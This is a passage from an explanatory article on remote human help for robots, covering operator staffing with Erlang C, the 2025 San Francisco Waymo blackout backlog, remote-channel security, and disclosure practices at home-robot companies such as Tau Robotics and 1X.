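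The software describes each point by its distance and direction from the start of the drawing, so the drawing can be anywhere on the whiteboard. It uses the most recent points (the last half-second of movement in the simulated tests) to predict the next small step. Then it adds the predicted point to the drawing and uses it to predict the one after that. An early error can therefore grow with every step, and the researchers leave measuring this effect to future work.

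The method, Gaussian process regression, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The arm stops when the uncertainty has passed a threshold and the arm is close to where the demonstration ended. High uncertainty in the middle of the drawing does not stop it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a practical system should use the uncertainty to decide whether each movement may go ahead, which would be much safer. They also expect difficulties with sudden impacts and with tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as most kitchen work. The predictions depend only on the arm's own positions, so a person's hand on the whiteboard would not change them.

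The operator in this experiment was driving because the researchers had planned it that way, not because the robot's autonomy had failed. The kitchen robot's operator, however, took over because the VLA could not open the drawer. Falling back on autonomy in such a case returns control to the system that failed, so if the connection drops, the VLA will probably pull on the jammed drawer again.

A developer can avoid this by having the software record the reason for each takeover. If the operator took over because the VLA failed, the robot should hold still and keep the VLA locked out until a person unlocks it. If the operator took over by choice, the robot might finish a short movement that engineers have tested, such as lowering a pan the last two centimetres onto a worktop. Even then, a motion filter and a separate sensor that detects people have to stay active.

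### Twelve operators for a hundred robots

A working connection is useless if nobody is free to answer. Suppose a company has 100 robots, and each needs help twice an hour for three minutes:

100 robots × 2 calls × 3 minutes = 600 minutes of help per hour

This keeps ten operators busy on average. With exactly ten, though, the queue would tend to keep growing, because calls come at irregular times and operators can't save idle minutes for later.

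Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive independently and vary in length. The table applies it to the 100 robots. The last column shows what happens if they all call at once and each call takes exactly three minutes.

| Operators on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait on a normal day | Longest wait if all 100 call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
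| 11 | 68% | 2 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 40 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 15 | 10% | 4 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 50 | almost none | almost zero | 3 minutes |

With 12 operators, the first 12 robots get help immediately, the next 12 after three minutes, and so on. The last four are in the ninth group, so they wait 8 × 3 = 24 minutes. Hiring three more operators almost eliminates the normal wait but shortens the longest one by only six minutes. A company that tracks only its average waiting time could overestimate how well its staff can handle a surge.

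Operators can change the order in which they answer robots' calls at no extra cost. A robot holding hot oil could wait 24 minutes if the software puts it last, or not at all if it goes first. Each robot needs to send its physical state with its request so that the software can sort the calls.

Many robots call for help at once when their problems share a cause. If the calls were independent, 100 robots would almost never call within the same minute. After a faulty software update, every robot that installed it may fail at the same task. An unfamiliar scene can have the same effect if many robots encounter it at once, as thousands of household robots might in the week when families put up Christmas trees.

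Companies can limit some of these surges by installing an update on a few robots first and waiting before sending it to the rest. When many robots need help with the same problem, one operator could send them all the same instruction, though a wrong instruction would then affect all of them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

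Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's regulator that a car waits until somebody answers its request. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help to continue. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. One car could stop several times, so the total is not the number of stalled cars, as some reports describe it.

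According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

The emergency hotline, the backup for when a car did not move, failed for the same reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. From July 2026, state law requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

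Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports this view, since each car was behaving as designed but the company kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, but they became a bottleneck once the fleet was much larger. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. Cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at them, according to a Waymo director in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

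This should work better than hiring a few more people because it removes the calls, but it also removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage without that check, though people had confirmed some of them. The change only deals with dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also block roads and damage buildings, and in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one.

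### From cars to other robots

Any fleet whose robots stop and wait for a person can develop the same backlog. Stopped robots can also block each other. According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing a jam of robotaxis may require freeing particular cars first. Warehouse robots in a narrow aisle would have the same problem, since answering calls in the order they arrive could leave the robot at the front until last.

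In other respects, household robots look safer than cars. A car that stops in an intersection immediately gets in other people's way, whereas a robot standing empty-handed in a kitchen can usually wait for hours, and its owner may be there to help.

A stopped car stays upright on its wheels, but a humanoid robot drains its battery keeping its balance. Waymo's remote workers mostly had to confirm that a car could go, which takes much less time than steering a robot arm until a ladle comes loose, so the same number of operators could help fewer household robots. A company also can't send someone into a locked house to collect a robot, as it can to collect a car from a public street.

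Household robots may also lose their connection more easily in a power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. A robot that runs on a battery but relies on the home's router would lose its operator within moments of the power failing, and could not join the queue for help.

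### A way in for intruders

Someone with unauthorised access to the remote channel could look through the robot's cameras and move its arms. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences. Researchers had concentrated on attacks through what robots see and through the commands that models send, and had studied networking and trust between robots comparatively little. Liu, Guo and colleagues caution that these counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen.

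The company can verify each operator's identity, encrypt the connection and give every operator access only to the robot they are currently helping. Limiting access matters most for a large fleet, because a single stolen account would otherwise give an attacker access to the robots in every home. The company could also require the owner to approve each session on a device in the house.

These measures may not keep every intruder out. The speed cap and person sensor that guard against an operator's mistakes also limit what an intruder can do, as long as no one can change their settings through the remote channel. The robot also has to be safe when its connection fails, because an intruder may be able to block a signal without being able to read it.

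### When the fallback does the driving

In late July 2026, the start-up Tau Robotics began sending humanoids into San Francisco homes to clean for $30 an hour. The Gadgeteer (2026) quotes the company's terms on the robot: "A person is controlling it." But the company's chief executive said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI control each robot jointly. One trained operator works with one robot for the whole visit.

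This arrangement avoids the queue because every robot has its own operator. But 100 robots working at once need 100 operators, compared with 12 in the earlier example, so the company has a strong financial reason to give each operator more robots as its AI improves. Because the operator is no longer just a fallback, the cleaning stops if the connection fails, and the next person who can help is whoever is at home. Tau requires an adult to stay for the full visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

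Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record everything. KTVU reports that supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors may also access the footage in some circumstances. Tau trains its models on the video without blurring faces, and customers can't opt out of the recording. The company keeps the footage indefinitely unless a customer asks to have it deleted, and it can't undo training already done on that footage.

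Tau has switched off the robots' microphones, so the operator can talk to the customer but can't hear them. This protects private conversations, but someone whose sleeve is caught can't get the operator's attention by shouting. The customer needs a stop button, or at least a gesture that the operator will notice on camera. Tau also lets customers mark rooms as off-limits, and the operator is told which ones before the visit. A workspace limit in the robot's software would be stronger protection, because it would still apply if the operator forgot or an intruder took control.

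The robot company 1X plans to use people less continuously. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reports that 1X intended to deliver its humanoid NEO to American homes in late 2026, with operators steering it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. On its website, quoted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), 1X writes that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule an expert for chores it doesn't know. But the company's chief executive acknowledged that people would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

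Both descriptions can be true if NEO doesn't know most chores when it arrives. But they would lead a buyer to expect very different things. An expert can teach the robot to load a dishwasher in a scheduled session, but that doesn't help when the robot gets stuck holding a pan.

1X gives owners more control over their privacy than Tau. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners decide when an operator may take control, can have people blurred in the operator's view, and can set no-go zones. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. Owners can also opt out of having their data used to improve NEO, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

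### What companies disclose

Tau discloses that a person is involved, but Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the news report it drew on gave no figures for autonomy. It also describes the staff as monitoring the robots, which is different from driving them. Gatsby, another cleaning service in San Francisco, had not fully explained what its remote operators can see or whether it stores video, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

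Promotional videos often reveal even less. In October 2026, Token Runner surveyed ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five didn't specify, and Token Runner could not check the last one. Figure also counts a test as failed if a person has to step in for safety. This is a good rule, and it would be more useful if every maker followed it and published the number of interventions.

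Companies can be reluctant to disclose stoppage figures and how they staff their remote help. Waymo first treated its stoppage figures as confidential, then released them three weeks later, after the regulator had asked for them. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, although KQED reports that the company gave figures of 70 operators and about 3,000 cars. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, but it doesn't show how many operators are on duty at any moment.

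A family choosing a robot would need to know how much of the time a person controls it remotely, how long it waits for help on a normal day and when many robots need help at once, and what it does when the connection fails. The company can calculate the first two from its own records and test the third by unplugging the router while the robot carries a pan of cold water.
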